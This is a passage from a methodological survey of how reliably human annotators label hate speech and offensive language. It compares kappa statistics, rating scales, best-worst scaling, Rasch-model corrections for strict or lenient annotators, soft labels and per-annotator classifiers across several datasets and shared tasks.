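3. How does the writer express it: through a derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotype, suggestion or threat? If it is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

The researchers then derived the label themselves, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority or its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat. Raw agreement was 84.6% for these derived labels and 76.8% for the direct judgements.

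The study reports Fleiss' kappas of 0.69 and 0.54 and Randolph's kappas of 0.58 and 0.48, but the two rows are probably swapped. Randolph's kappa assumes that guessers choose every category equally often. With two categories, its formula turns the raw agreement of 84.6% and 76.8% into 0.69 and 0.54, so the Fleiss values are most likely 0.58 and 0.48. The improvement in Fleiss' kappa would then be 0.10 instead of 0.15.

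Guided questions may help for two reasons. First, each question is easier than the one it replaces. People who disagree about where hate speech begins may still agree that a comment is about migrants and proposes doing something to them. Second, the researchers' rule sets the same threshold for everyone. If one annotator ticks "insult" and another "stereotype", the rule gives "not hate speech" in both cases, so their disagreement disappears from the final label. The annotators did agree least on the third question, about how the writer expressed the attitude. The finer labels were less reliable than the label the researchers built from them.

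Some of the gain may also come from a stricter definition. If the Fleiss values are 0.58 and 0.48, the first group called about a third of the comments hate speech, while only about a quarter qualified under the rule. With 15 comments, a change of view on one or two could account for much of the difference. The researchers had also chosen three of the 15 for their ambiguity. They illustrate this kind of ambiguity with a comment asking the authorities to let a Nigerian woman in Malta "unite with her daughter in Nigeria", which could be sympathy or a call to deport her.

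Guided questions do not remove differences between annotators. Some of the Maltese participants said they were tempted to call a comment negative simply because they disagreed with it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had six annotators answer two guiding questions about each of 200 TikTok posts, and derived an "anti-immigrant" label from the answers. Kappa for the derived label ranged from 0.32 to 0.74 across pairs of annotators, about the same spread as for the questions. One annotator's answers produced the label for 34–37% of items, compared with 16–29% for the others. The study had no comparison group without the questions, so agreement might have been lower without them.

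### Agreement among the posts that are left

In many projects, annotators give a finer label only to posts that have passed an earlier test, and agreement on that label is calculated only for those posts. In the Twitter moderation study, three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets as hate, offensive or neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. Two annotators then decided whether the tweets that a majority had labelled as hate were violent, meaning they contained explicit calls for physical harm or extermination, or direct threats. Cohen's kappa for this question averaged 0.67 across the eight languages.

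The second question covers only tweets that both annotators called hateful, so a higher kappa there does not show that people agree better about violence than about hate. In the example with 200 posts, both annotators called 40 posts hate, and only one of them did so for another ten. Suppose the project asks whether the 40 are violent, and the annotators agree on 36, with the posts split evenly between violent and not violent. Kappa is then 0.80. But of the 50 posts that at least one annotator considered hateful, they gave the same final label to only 36, or 72%. They disagreed about violence on four of the others, and the remaining ten never reached the second question.

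The definition of violent hate is also fairly concrete, which probably contributed to the higher score. If the study had used four labels from the start (violent hate, other hate, offensive and neutral), overall kappa would still have been about 0.50, because hateful tweets are rare. Only 114 of the 45,000 tweets in the English sample reached the second question.

Such small numbers also make the scores unstable. About one hateful tweet in twelve was violent, so the 114 English tweets would include only about ten violent ones. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for Spanish to 0.79 for Indonesian, which had 84 tweets. In four other samples of English tweets, from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, average agreement fell from 0.57 on the three labels to 0.49 on violence. The American sample had the second-highest kappa of the twelve samples on the three labels (0.64) and the lowest on violence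 (0.39). A conditional score is therefore not always higher, and the average of 0.67 depends on which samples are included.

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) reports kappa only for items to which both of its annotators assigned a moral label, using lenient weights that treat confusion between neighbouring categories as minor. The scores for its three classes were 0.81, 0.67 and 0.61. They exclude disagreements in which one annotator saw a moral issue and the other left the field empty. Readers can judge such scores only if the project also publishes how many items each annotator labelled and how many both labelled.

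## Is a scale more reliable than a set of categories?

However many categories a scheme has, annotators must decide which side of a boundary a mild insult falls on. Some researchers avoid this by asking how offensive a text is instead of which category it fits. Ross and colleagues suggested predicting how hateful a text is after their trouble with the German tweets, and *Annotating for Hate Speech* treats hate speech as part of a continuum of discriminatory language. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, compare yes-or-no labels to a weather forecast that can only predict "hot" or "cold". With a temperature scale, people can agree on the reading even if they disagree about what counts as hot.

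Suppose two annotators both find "Our mayor is a clueless old fool" mildly rude. If they must answer yes or no, one may call it offensive and the other not, which is a complete disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, they might choose 1 and 2, and a version of alpha for ordered scales counts that as a small difference. But a scale also creates disagreements, because two people who would both have said yes to a vicious slur may choose 3 and 4.

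### The same tweets labelled three ways

Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, tested this directly. They collected 4,000 Italian tweets with keywords about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and had crowdworkers label all of them under three schemes, with at least three workers per tweet:

- In the binary scheme, workers decided whether a tweet was hate speech.
- On the rating scale, they chose +1 (positive), 0 (neutral or unclear), −1 (negative but polite), −2 (insulting) or −3 (inciting hatred or violence).
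- In best-worst scaling, they saw four tweets at a time and picked the most hateful and the least hateful.

A scale can separate borderline cases from harmless ones when a binary scheme does not. In the binary scheme, the researchers answered "no" for the tweet "Migrants always get a seat and never pay", which puts it in the same class as a recommendation of a good article about migration. On the rating scale, they gave the tweet −1 and the recommendation 0.

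The crowdsourcing platform gave each tweet an agreement score that accounted for the workers' track records. The score was perfect for about 70% of tweets in the binary scheme, 40% in best-worst scaling and 25% on the rating scale. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, and chance explains much of the gap. In the binary scheme, about 16% of tweets were labelled hate speech, and three people guessing in that proportion would all agree 60% of the time. They would all agree about 15% of the time if they guessed in the proportions reported for the rating scale, and 6% of the time if they guessed which of four tweets was the most hateful. Compared with guessing, best-worst scaling may therefore have produced the best agreement, though this is a rough estimate.

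The rating scale gave a different distribution of tweets. Poletto and colleagues averaged the ratings for each tweet and report that 27% were neutral or positive, half were negative but polite, 20% were insulting and under 3% were incitement. Only 145 tweets (under 4%) had an average of −1.5 or lower, so many of the "insulting" tweets must have had averages closer to "polite", and simple rounding can't have produced these groups.

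The researchers then trained a support vector machine on each set of labels. It used only short sequences of words, so its scores are of historical interest. To compare the schemes, they converted the two scales back into yes-or-no labels at several thresholds. The last column of the table shows the F1 score, calculated from the number of tweets, for a system that labels every tweet hate speech.

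| Labels | Tweets counted as hate speech | Classifier's F1 on hate speech | F1 if every tweet is called hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst score, threshold 0 | 1,782 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Best-worst score, threshold 0.25 | 1,020 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average rating, threshold −0.5 | 1,014 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Binary scheme | 635 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Best-worst score, threshold 0.5 | 508 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
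| Average rating, threshold −1.0 | 409 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Best-worst score, threshold 0.75 | 153 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Average rating, threshold −1.5 | 145 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Poletto and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling gives the best training data, because it has the highest scores in this column and, at low thresholds, a slightly higher average over both classes (0.644 against 0.627 for the binary scheme). But F1 on hate speech rises almost automatically as more tweets count as hate speech, and the top score of 0.60 is slightly lower than the score from calling every tweet hateful. In a fairer comparison, with thresholds that produce similar numbers of hateful tweets, best-worst scaling beats the rating scale clearly at about 1,000 tweets and marginally elsewhere. It has no clear advantage over the binary labels, which gave the largest improvement over the simple baseline.

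Each classifier was also tested on labels from its own scheme, so a good score shows that those labels were easy to learn. The experiment cannot show which scheme's labels were closest to what people found hateful. Annotators took about twice as long with the rating scale as with the binary scheme, for almost the same pay. Best-worst scaling took the most time and cost the most money.

### Choosing the most and the least offensive

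In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used best-worst scaling to score the offensiveness of 6,000 English Reddit comments. Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most and the least offensive. These two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons. If A is the most offensive and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown.

A comment's score is the share of its appearances in which annotators choose it as most offensive, minus the share in which they choose it as least offensive. Suppose the post about the mayor appears 12 times, and annotators choose it as most offensive seven times and as least offensive once. Its score is 7/12 − 1/12, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

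This method is attractive because annotators don't have to decide where offensiveness begins. An annotator who objects to almost everything and one who objects to almost nothing can still pick the same comment as the worst of four. The method should also help when reading many vicious comments has hardened annotators, since they can still tell which of two mild comments is worse.

The scores are relative, however. Every set of four produces one "most" and one "least", so if all comments appear equally often, their average score is exactly 0, no matter how offensive the collection is. In a collection of death threats, the post about the mayor would score close to −1. Best-worst scaling therefore shows how a comment compares with the rest of the collection, but cannot show what proportion of the collection is offensive.

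A score can also hide disagreement. If half the annotators read a comment as a cruel insult and half as an affectionate joke, they might choose it as most offensive six times and least offensive six times. It would then score 0, the same as a comment that nobody picked as either. Hada and colleagues published the individual choices as well as the scores, so users can tell the two cases apart.

### What a reliability of 0.88 means

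Hada and colleagues measured split-half reliability because kappa would have counted useful disagreement as unreliability. If two comments are equally offensive, annotators should split over which is worse, and that split gives the comments similar scores. The researchers randomly divided the annotations for each set of four comments into two halves, calculated all the scores separately from each half, and correlated the results. Over 100 random divisions, the average correlation was 0.88.

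That figure is much higher than the kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 that are common for offensive language, but not directly comparable with them. Kappa measures how well one person's labels match another's, while split-half reliability measures how well the average of one group matches the average of another. Averages are steadier because individual quirks partly cancel out. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, recommend that projects using aggregated labels report the reliability of the aggregate as well as that of individual ratings.

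In Ruddit, each comment appeared in eight sets and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment and about 24 in each half. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, two halves of that size will correlate at 0.88 even if single judgements correlate at only about 0.23. The survey by Ross and colleagues produced similarly stable group results from yes-or-no answers, so much of Ruddit's stability may come from the number of judgements rather than from the scale.

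The figure of 0.88 may also be slightly too high. Both halves use the same sets of four comments, so a comment that happened to appear mostly beside very offensive ones will score too low in both halves, and the correlation won't reflect this error.

### Correcting for strict and lenient annotators

Kennedy and colleagues combined several questions into one scale and corrected it for the habits of individual annotators. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the later form of the resulting corpus, which began with 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and 11,143 American crowdworkers. For comments that concerned an identity group, the workers answered ten questions with ordered answers. Nine covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends the group, and whether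 it treats the group as inferior. The tenth was directly about hate speech. With four workers per comment, a score is usually based on 40 answers.

The researchers turned these answers into a score using a model that Georg Rasch developed for school and intelligence tests. In a test, a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here, the comment replaces the pupil, and its "ability" is how hateful it is. Sentiment is an easy question (difficulty −2.62) because even mildly hostile comments get high ratings on it, while genocide is a hard one (3.11) because only extreme comments do. A later extension of the model also accounts for how severe or generous the examiner is.

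The model predicts how likely an annotator is to choose a given answer rather than the one just below it, for example "strongly agree" rather than "agree":

log(*P*(k) / *P*(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

The logarithm of these odds equals the comment's hatefulness (θ), minus the difficulty of the question (δ), minus the severity of the annotator (α), minus the difficulty of that particular step between answers (τ). A severe annotator gives low ratings for hate, just as a severe examiner gives low marks, and so is lenient towards the comment.

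One example comment, in which the writer abuses an immigrant for not speaking the language, has a hatefulness of 1.18. Annotators are asked whether it is hate speech, a yes-or-no question with a difficulty of 0.86. Because there are only two answers, the step term is zero. In this example, a strict annotator, who sees hate easily, has a severity of −1, and a lenient one has a severity of +1.

| | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
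|---|---|---|
| Severity (α) | −1 | +1 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 1.18 − 0.86 + 1 = 1.32 | 1.18 − 0.86 − 1 = −0.68 |
| Chance of answering yes | 79% | 34% |
| Hatefulness at which a yes and a no are equally likely | −0.14 | 1.86 |

The last row shows how the correction works. If four people like the strict annotator split two to two on a comment, the estimate of its hatefulness from this question alone is about −0.14. The same split among four people like the lenient annotator gives an estimate of 1.86. A majority vote would be tied in both cases.

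The model can estimate annotators' severity only if their work overlaps. Each annotator rated 26 comments, six of which came from a small reference set that hundreds of others also rated. An annotator who regularly rates these comments higher than others do must be strict. The remaining comments overlapped too, so even annotators who had no comments in common were connected through other annotators.

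Kennedy and colleagues argue that this makes agreement between annotators unnecessary as a measure of quality, because the model can allow for someone who rates low, as long as they do so consistently. Agreement was poor, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions and highest for the direct question about hate speech. Alpha rose on every question when the researchers merged answers, for example by cutting the five options for violence to two. Workers apparently could not use all the steps consistently, which suggests that adding steps does not necessarily improve measurement.

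The comment scores nevertheless had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that an estimated 94% of the variation between scores reflects real differences between comments. Like Ruddit's 0.88, this figure describes the combined result of many answers, so it cannot be compared with a kappa. It also covers only the annotators who remained after screening. In the later version, the researchers excluded about a quarter of the workers, for reasons such as erratic answers, working too fast and extreme severity. The correction therefore applies only to moderately strict or lenient annotators.

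### One scale or several?

The Rasch model assumes that annotators agree about the order of the comments and differ only in how strict they are, with each annotator equally strict about every comment. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found evidence that this is not quite true. Annotators of the same corpus were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group, which a single severity value per annotator can't express.

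The effect may be small. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) tested whether the wording that predicted high scores for the corpus's comments targeting people of colour differed between white annotators and annotators of colour. It did, but the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after they accounted for the wording itself and average differences between the groups. White annotators gave slightly higher scores on average, the reverse of what the earlier finding would suggest.

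Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*. Ten annotators decided whether each of 3,000 social media comments about immigration was racist. The strictest found 1,575 racist comments and the most lenient 379, and alpha was 0.389. If the annotators had differed only in strictness, one scale with ten thresholds would have described their answers. The researchers estimated the number of scales from the data and found two, each for a separate group of annotators. The scales correlated at 0.60, so a comment that one group considered very racist could be fairly mild to the other. The groups differed most over politically charged language. Ten people are too few to show how common such groups are, but the result suggests that part of the disagreement is about what racism is.

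Annotators can also split into two opposing groups on a graded scale. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a tweet joking that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day because fake news is then acceptable. The options were 0 for not offensive, 1 for maybe and 2 for offensive. Three people chose 0 and three chose 2. The average is 1, so a project that published only averages would record "maybe", which nobody chose.

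They propose an opposition index to detect such cases:

index = 2 × min(*P*(low), *P*(high)) × (1 − *P*(middle))

The three terms are the shares of raters who chose the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The tweet about Trump has an index of 1, the maximum. If all six people had chosen "maybe", the average would be the same, but the index would be 0. Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict from the text alone which items would divide people. The models tended to underestimate opposition on the most polarised items, so a project can't rely on them to find splits that the average hides and needs to publish the individual ratings.

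### Moderation and law still need a yes or no

A moderator has to remove the post about the mayor or leave it up, and a court has to convict or acquit, so someone must choose a threshold on the scale. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* gives rough thresholds for that corpus, with scores above 0.5 counted as hate speech, scores below −1 as supportive or counter hate, and those in between as neutral or ambiguous.

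Disagreement returns when a threshold turns scores into labels. One of the reference comments implies that some people behave as they do simply because they are Arab. It scored 0.90, so it counts as hate speech at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1, and the ratings don't show which threshold is right. In the Italian experiment, moving the threshold on the rating scale from −0.5 to −1.0 changed the label of 605 tweets, about 15% of the collection.

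Comments near the threshold are also the most likely to be misplaced. Scores in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a reliability of 0.94 implies a typical error of about 0.5. An ordinary comment with a score of 0.9, based on four annotators, has roughly a one in five chance of having a true score below the 0.5 threshold. The models that Hada and colleagues trained also made larger errors in the middle of the scale than at its ends.

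A scale still has a practical advantage over yes-or-no labels, because the platform can set one threshold that everybody can see and move it later. With yes-or-no labels, each annotator applies a private threshold, and a platform that changes its policy may have to label everything again. As Kennedy and colleagues point out, a platform using a scale can also set several thresholds, and perhaps add a warning to some posts and remove others.

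A single scale of hatefulness works less well for the law, which often depends on what kind of thing someone said rather than how hateful it was. A politely worded call to violence may be a crime, yet it could well score lower than a stream of insults that may be legal, because most of the ten questions concern hostility and contempt. A project that serves prosecutors would do better to keep the separate answers about violence and genocide than to rely on the combined score.

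## Does higher agreement make a better gold standard?

Researchers can usually raise agreement by merging categories, tightening the rules or dropping the posts that annotators disagree about, but this does not necessarily make the labels more valid. A label is reliable if other annotators with the same instructions would also give it. It is valid if it captures what the researchers want to measure, for example whether a post attacks people because of their origin. Kappa and alpha measure only reliability.

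Low reliability limits validity. If a post has one right answer and two annotators disagree about it, at least one is wrong. However, high reliability does not guarantee validity, because the annotators may all make the same mistake.

### A rule that everyone can follow

If a project replaced its definition of hate speech with the rule "any slur counts as hate" and gave its annotators a list of slurs, they would agree almost perfectly, because spotting a listed word takes no judgement. But the rule would miss "Refugees are parasites who commit half of all crimes", which contains no slur. Annotators would also have to label as hate posts by people who use a slur for their own group as a joke between friends, or who report that a stranger shouted one at them.

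The table compares the two approaches on 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 are hateful by the project's definition. Slurs appear in 40 of the hateful posts and 60 of the harmless ones. Annotators who use the definition each recognise 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly mark 2% of the others as hateful, and they make their mistakes independently.

| | Slur rule | Judging by the definition |
|---|---|---|
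| Posts each annotator marks | 100 | 98 |
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Hateful posts found | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless posts marked | 60 | 18 |

A team that went by kappa alone would choose the slur rule, although most of the posts it marks are harmless.

Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, tried something close to this rule. Five researchers relabelled 100 texts from HateXplain and 100 from the Jigsaw comments, and three of them relabelled 100 from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. They gave each text two labels. The "strict" label was offensive if the text contained any word on the annotator's own mental list, and the "relaxed" label followed the annotator's values.

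On the Jigsaw comments, the researchers were unanimous on 82% of the strict labels and 64% of the relaxed ones. The strict rule raised unanimous agreement only slightly on HateXplain (61% against 58%) and not at all on the third collection (64% for both). Each researcher had a private list of offensive words, which may explain the small gains. They also didn't always follow the rule. They gave the strict label "offensive" to a crude joke about a girl that contains no offensive word.

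On the Social Bias texts, the strict labels matched the original ones in only 54 of 100 cases, and about 48 would match by chance. The relaxed labels matched in 86. The published totals imply that the strict rule missed about 32 of the 60 texts originally labelled offensive and labelled about 13 others offensive. The strict labels, however, agreed much better with Detoxify, an automatic detector (83%, against 58% for the relaxed labels). Arhin and colleagues treat agreement with detectors as a sign of good labels, but it could mean that Detoxify, like the strict rule, reacts to offensive words.

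Something similar may have happened in OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive tweets whose guidelines counted profanity as offensive. Pedersen (2020), in *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, entered a simple system that missed half of the 1,080 tweets with the gold label "offensive". Pedersen read ten random samples of ten missed tweets each, and every sample contained two to five that were arguably not offensive. In some of the doubtful cases, the gold label seemed to follow automatically from a single word, as with a tweet that used the N-word in what may have been a compliment. The exact numbers are weak evidence, because Pedersen's system came 79th out of 85 and nobody else checked the samples.

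For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had new crowdworkers relabel 1,173 tweets from the same test set. At least four of the five workers agreed on 90% of the tweets, and the new majority differed from the official label on only 6.4%. This agreement doesn't answer Pedersen's objection, because the new instructions also counted profanity as offensive. The labels may be valid for a children's website that bans swearing, but on a platform that wants to find abuse they would penalise friendly conversation that includes swearing, however consistently people apply the rule.

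### Training and testing on disputed tweets

In their main experiment, Leonardelli and colleagues tested how disagreement among annotators affects a classifier. They built the collection of 10,753 tweets from which Sandri and colleagues later took their disputed ones. Because random tweets would have been mostly uncontroversial, Leonardelli's team ran five BERT classifiers and chose equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers agreed unanimously, split four to one or split three to two.

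Five crowdworkers judged each tweet. They were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. Carelessness probably explains few of these splits, because the project had screened out poor workers.

They trained BERT, now an old model, on balanced sets of 900 tweets from each level of agreement and on combinations of these sets.

| Tweets used for training | Number | F1 on the test tweets |
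|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Split four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Split three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Split three to two, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |

The classifier learned much more from the majority labels of the most disputed tweets than from random labels. But it learned as much from 900 unanimous tweets as from all 2,700 tweets together.

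Disagreement mattered even more in the test set. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.860 on unanimous tweets, 0.768 on those split four to one and 0.574 on those split three to two. Training on disputed tweets did not help it with other disputed tweets. The systems entered in OffensEval also did worse as disagreement rose, with average scores of 0.915, 0.817 and 0.656.

Their high overall scores are therefore due in large part to the shortage of disputed tweets in that test set. Leonardelli and colleagues recommend including more disputed tweets in future tests. They estimate that people would split three to two on about 12% of the tweets they originally collected, so a test set full of disputed tweets would be unrepresentative too. Reporting a separate score for each level of agreement avoids both problems.

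A project that removes disputed posts will therefore often get a slightly better training set and a misleading test set.

### The border between hate and offence

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the June 2026 study of HateXplain, found a similar gap between agreed and disputed posts. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 posts in the test set. In 405 of these (42.6%), they used only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive", so they disagreed only about how bad the post was.

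The study treats this as evidence that disagreement is concentrated on the border between hate and offence. That border is the largest single source of disputes, accounting for more than the third that an even spread over the three pairs of labels would produce. But most disputes (57%) involved someone who found the post normal. The middle category, "offensive", was the most disputed, with disagreement on 68% of the posts where it won the vote, against 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts. Some of this would happen on any three-step scale, because the middle step has a neighbour on both sides.

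The researchers trained one version of BERT on majority votes and another on soft labels. A third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make its prediction.

| | Majority votes | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts disputed between hate and offence | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
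| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on the border between hate and offence | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Neither alternative closed the 22-point gap between agreed and disputed posts. Separate outputs widened it to 28 points, although they lowered the model's confidence in its wrong predictions.

The researchers conclude that better training methods cannot solve the problem and that projects must change how they annotate, for instance by using a graded scale of harm. That may be right, but the experiment covers only one dataset and one old model, and it depends on treating the majority vote as correct for every disputed post.

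### What a split vote can tell us about a system

Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a post offensive and 40% would not. A perfect system, meaning one that always gives the answer most people would give, would label it offensive. If three people annotate the post, the chance of two "offensive" votes and one "not offensive" is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance of the reverse is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.288. Among panels that split, the share with an "offensive" majority is therefore 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.288) = 60%.

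The perfect system therefore gets 60% on such posts, and the same calculation also gives 60% for five people who split three to two. In general, when the vote is as close as possible, the perfect system matches the recorded majority only as often as a randomly chosen person would agree with the system.

The models' score of 58% on HateXplain's disputed posts is therefore hard to interpret. If opinion on those posts is typically divided 60 to 40, the models were already close to the best possible score. If it is typically divided 80 to 20, and one of the three crowdworkers happened to be in the minority or made a mistake, the models did badly. Three votes per post are too few to tell which is true. Even the crowdworkers who cast the votes would have averaged only 67%, because one of the three was outvoted on each post.

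Another mismatch was that the model with separate outputs estimated the average opinion of 106 annotators, but the researchers compared its answer with the majority opinion of three particular people.

Tied votes make even worse gold labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which some texts had an even number of annotators. When the vote was tied, the organisers chose the gold label at random, so no system could expect to be right more than half the time on those texts. On texts where between 40% and 60% of annotators had chosen a given label, the hard labels from the 14 best systems were wrong 46% of the time. That is close to chance, but part of the error comes from the gold labels.

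A more informative test compares a system's estimate with the share of annotators who chose each label, or with a human benchmark, such as how often a new annotator matches the existing majority. Both comparisons need more than three annotators per text to give stable results.

### Four ways to handle a split

Suppose two of three annotators call a post hate speech and the third doesn't. The project has four main options.

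| Method | Result for the post | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Hate speech" | The label of a contested post depends on who happened to be asked |
| Expert adjudication | Whatever the expert decides | The expert's time, and one person's threshold for every contested post |
| Soft label | 67% hate speech, 33% not | Many annotators per post for a stable share |
| Separate predictions | One predicted label per annotator | Many labels from each annotator, stored with an identifier |

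Majority voting is easy to apply, but it can give some annotators a lot of influence. Arhin and colleagues found that a single annotator had labelled 5,730 of HateXplain's 20,148 posts, or 28%.

When an expert adjudicates disagreements, the gold label can depend on who is chosen as the expert. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of aggression in tweets about gangs, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and gave different labels from graduate students, although the expert could have come from either group.

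Soft labels record how annotators split, but three annotators can produce only four values: 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If 60% of people would call a text offensive, a soft label from three annotators is typically off by 28 percentage points, and one from 20 annotators by 11. Confidence ratings can give finer values from a small team.

### Predicting each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that majority votes lose individual annotators' consistency as well as the minority's opinion. Suppose the same insult occurs in two posts and different people label each post. If most of the first group find it hateful and most of the second do not, the gold labels contradict each other, even though every annotator was consistent. Training a system to predict each annotator's labels separately, rather than the majority vote, avoids this contradiction.

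They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Their preferred model shares one BERT network among all the annotators and has a separate output for each. It takes a majority vote over its 18 predictions to produce a single label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 against the majority label | Training time |
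|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A complete model per annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, separate outputs | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model scored about two points higher than the one trained on majority votes, and its results varied less between runs. Precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) rose by almost ten points, but recall (the share of hateful posts that it flagged) fell by almost nine. A platform that worries more about missed hate speech than about false alarms might prefer the majority-vote model.

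Separate outputs did better here than on HateXplain, perhaps because there was far more data per person. The Gab annotators had labelled 4,807 posts each on average, while the HateXplain model had an output for anyone with at least 50 training posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues saw the same effect when recognising six emotions in Reddit posts. With all 82 annotators, separate outputs beat majority votes on two emotions. With only the 53 who had more than 1,000 labels each, they did so on four. The differences were small in both cases.

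Disagreement among the 18 separate predictions also indicates when the model's answer is less reliable. The researchers measured it by multiplying the share of "hateful" predictions by the share of "not hateful" ones, which gives 0 for unanimity and 0.25 for an even split. The average was 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. A platform could send posts with high values to human moderators. It may not need separate predictions for this purpose alone, though, because a single model trained to predict how much the annotators would disagree tracked their actual disagreement about as well (a correlation of 0.47).

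Predicting each annotator's labels separately is hard to scale to thousands of crowdworkers, unless the project groups them by how they label. It also requires individual labels, which many published datasets lack. Publishing those labels carries a privacy risk, because a model of how one person reacts to hate speech about religion or migration may reveal that person's politics. The separate predictions also fail to protect minority opinions if the project drops the outputs that lower its score against the majority label, because this removes the annotators who disagree with the majority.

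### The "Learning With Disagreements" competitions

Since 2021, a series of competitions called "Learning With Disagreements" has tested how well systems can predict the split among annotators instead of a single label. The 2023 edition focused on hate speech, misogyny and abuse, and 30 teams submitted predictions. The two best teams trained on soft labels, but some of the worst did too, so this training method alone did not guarantee a good result.

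The organisers scored systems by cross-entropy, which penalises a system for giving low probability to the labels that annotators chose. A perfect prediction scores 0 when annotators are unanimous but 0.69 when they are evenly divided. The best result was 0.235 on tweets about Brexit and 0.469 on Arabic tweets about women, and part of that difference arises only because the Arabic annotators were more divided.

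*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition of the shared task, in which fifteen teams took part. This edition replaced cross-entropy with simpler distances between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label. It also added a second task, predicting each annotator's answer. None of the four datasets concerned offensive language. The closest contained 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages, which 506 annotators had judged for irony.

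The best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average when it predicted the share of annotators who saw irony in a text, compared with about 26 for giving every text the most frequent distribution in the training data. When predicting individual annotators' labels, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, against 31.6% for always giving the most common label. It was the only system to beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Predicting one person's reading of an ironic reply was evidently very hard, even for the winning large language model.

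The three highest-ranked teams all predicted individuals' answers first and calculated the shares from those predictions. The winner showed its model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible, which brought large gains. Age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference to that model, though nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller one. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the answers of people they had not seen before, which a platform would need to know to predict its users' reactions.

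EXIST, a related competition on sexism in social media, added physiological data in 2026. According to CLEF, the European evaluation forum that hosts it, the data include the heart rate, brain activity and eye movements of people exposed to potentially sexist content. These measurements may reveal reactions that people don't report, but a raised heart rate doesn't show that someone judges a post to be sexist, so it is also open to question whether they are a valid basis for gold labels.

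### Doubt that a model can learn, and doubt that it can't

Whether a model can learn when to be unsure seems to depend on why the annotators disagreed. Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) tested this in *Scaling and Disagreements* with a method derived from temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a model's confidence. A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. Temperature scaling first divides the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 changes the scores to 1 and 0, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. The model still ranks the same category highest, but with less confidence.

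Ordinary temperature scaling uses one number for all the data. Uma and colleagues instead let the model learn a separate adjustment for each item and category during training, and added this method to models trained on soft labels from five datasets. If an item looks doubtful, the model can flatten its probabilities, which also reduces the item's influence on training. These adjustments can change which category the model predicts, so they can raise or lower accuracy.

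| Data | Main reason for disagreement | Accuracy without the adjustment | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
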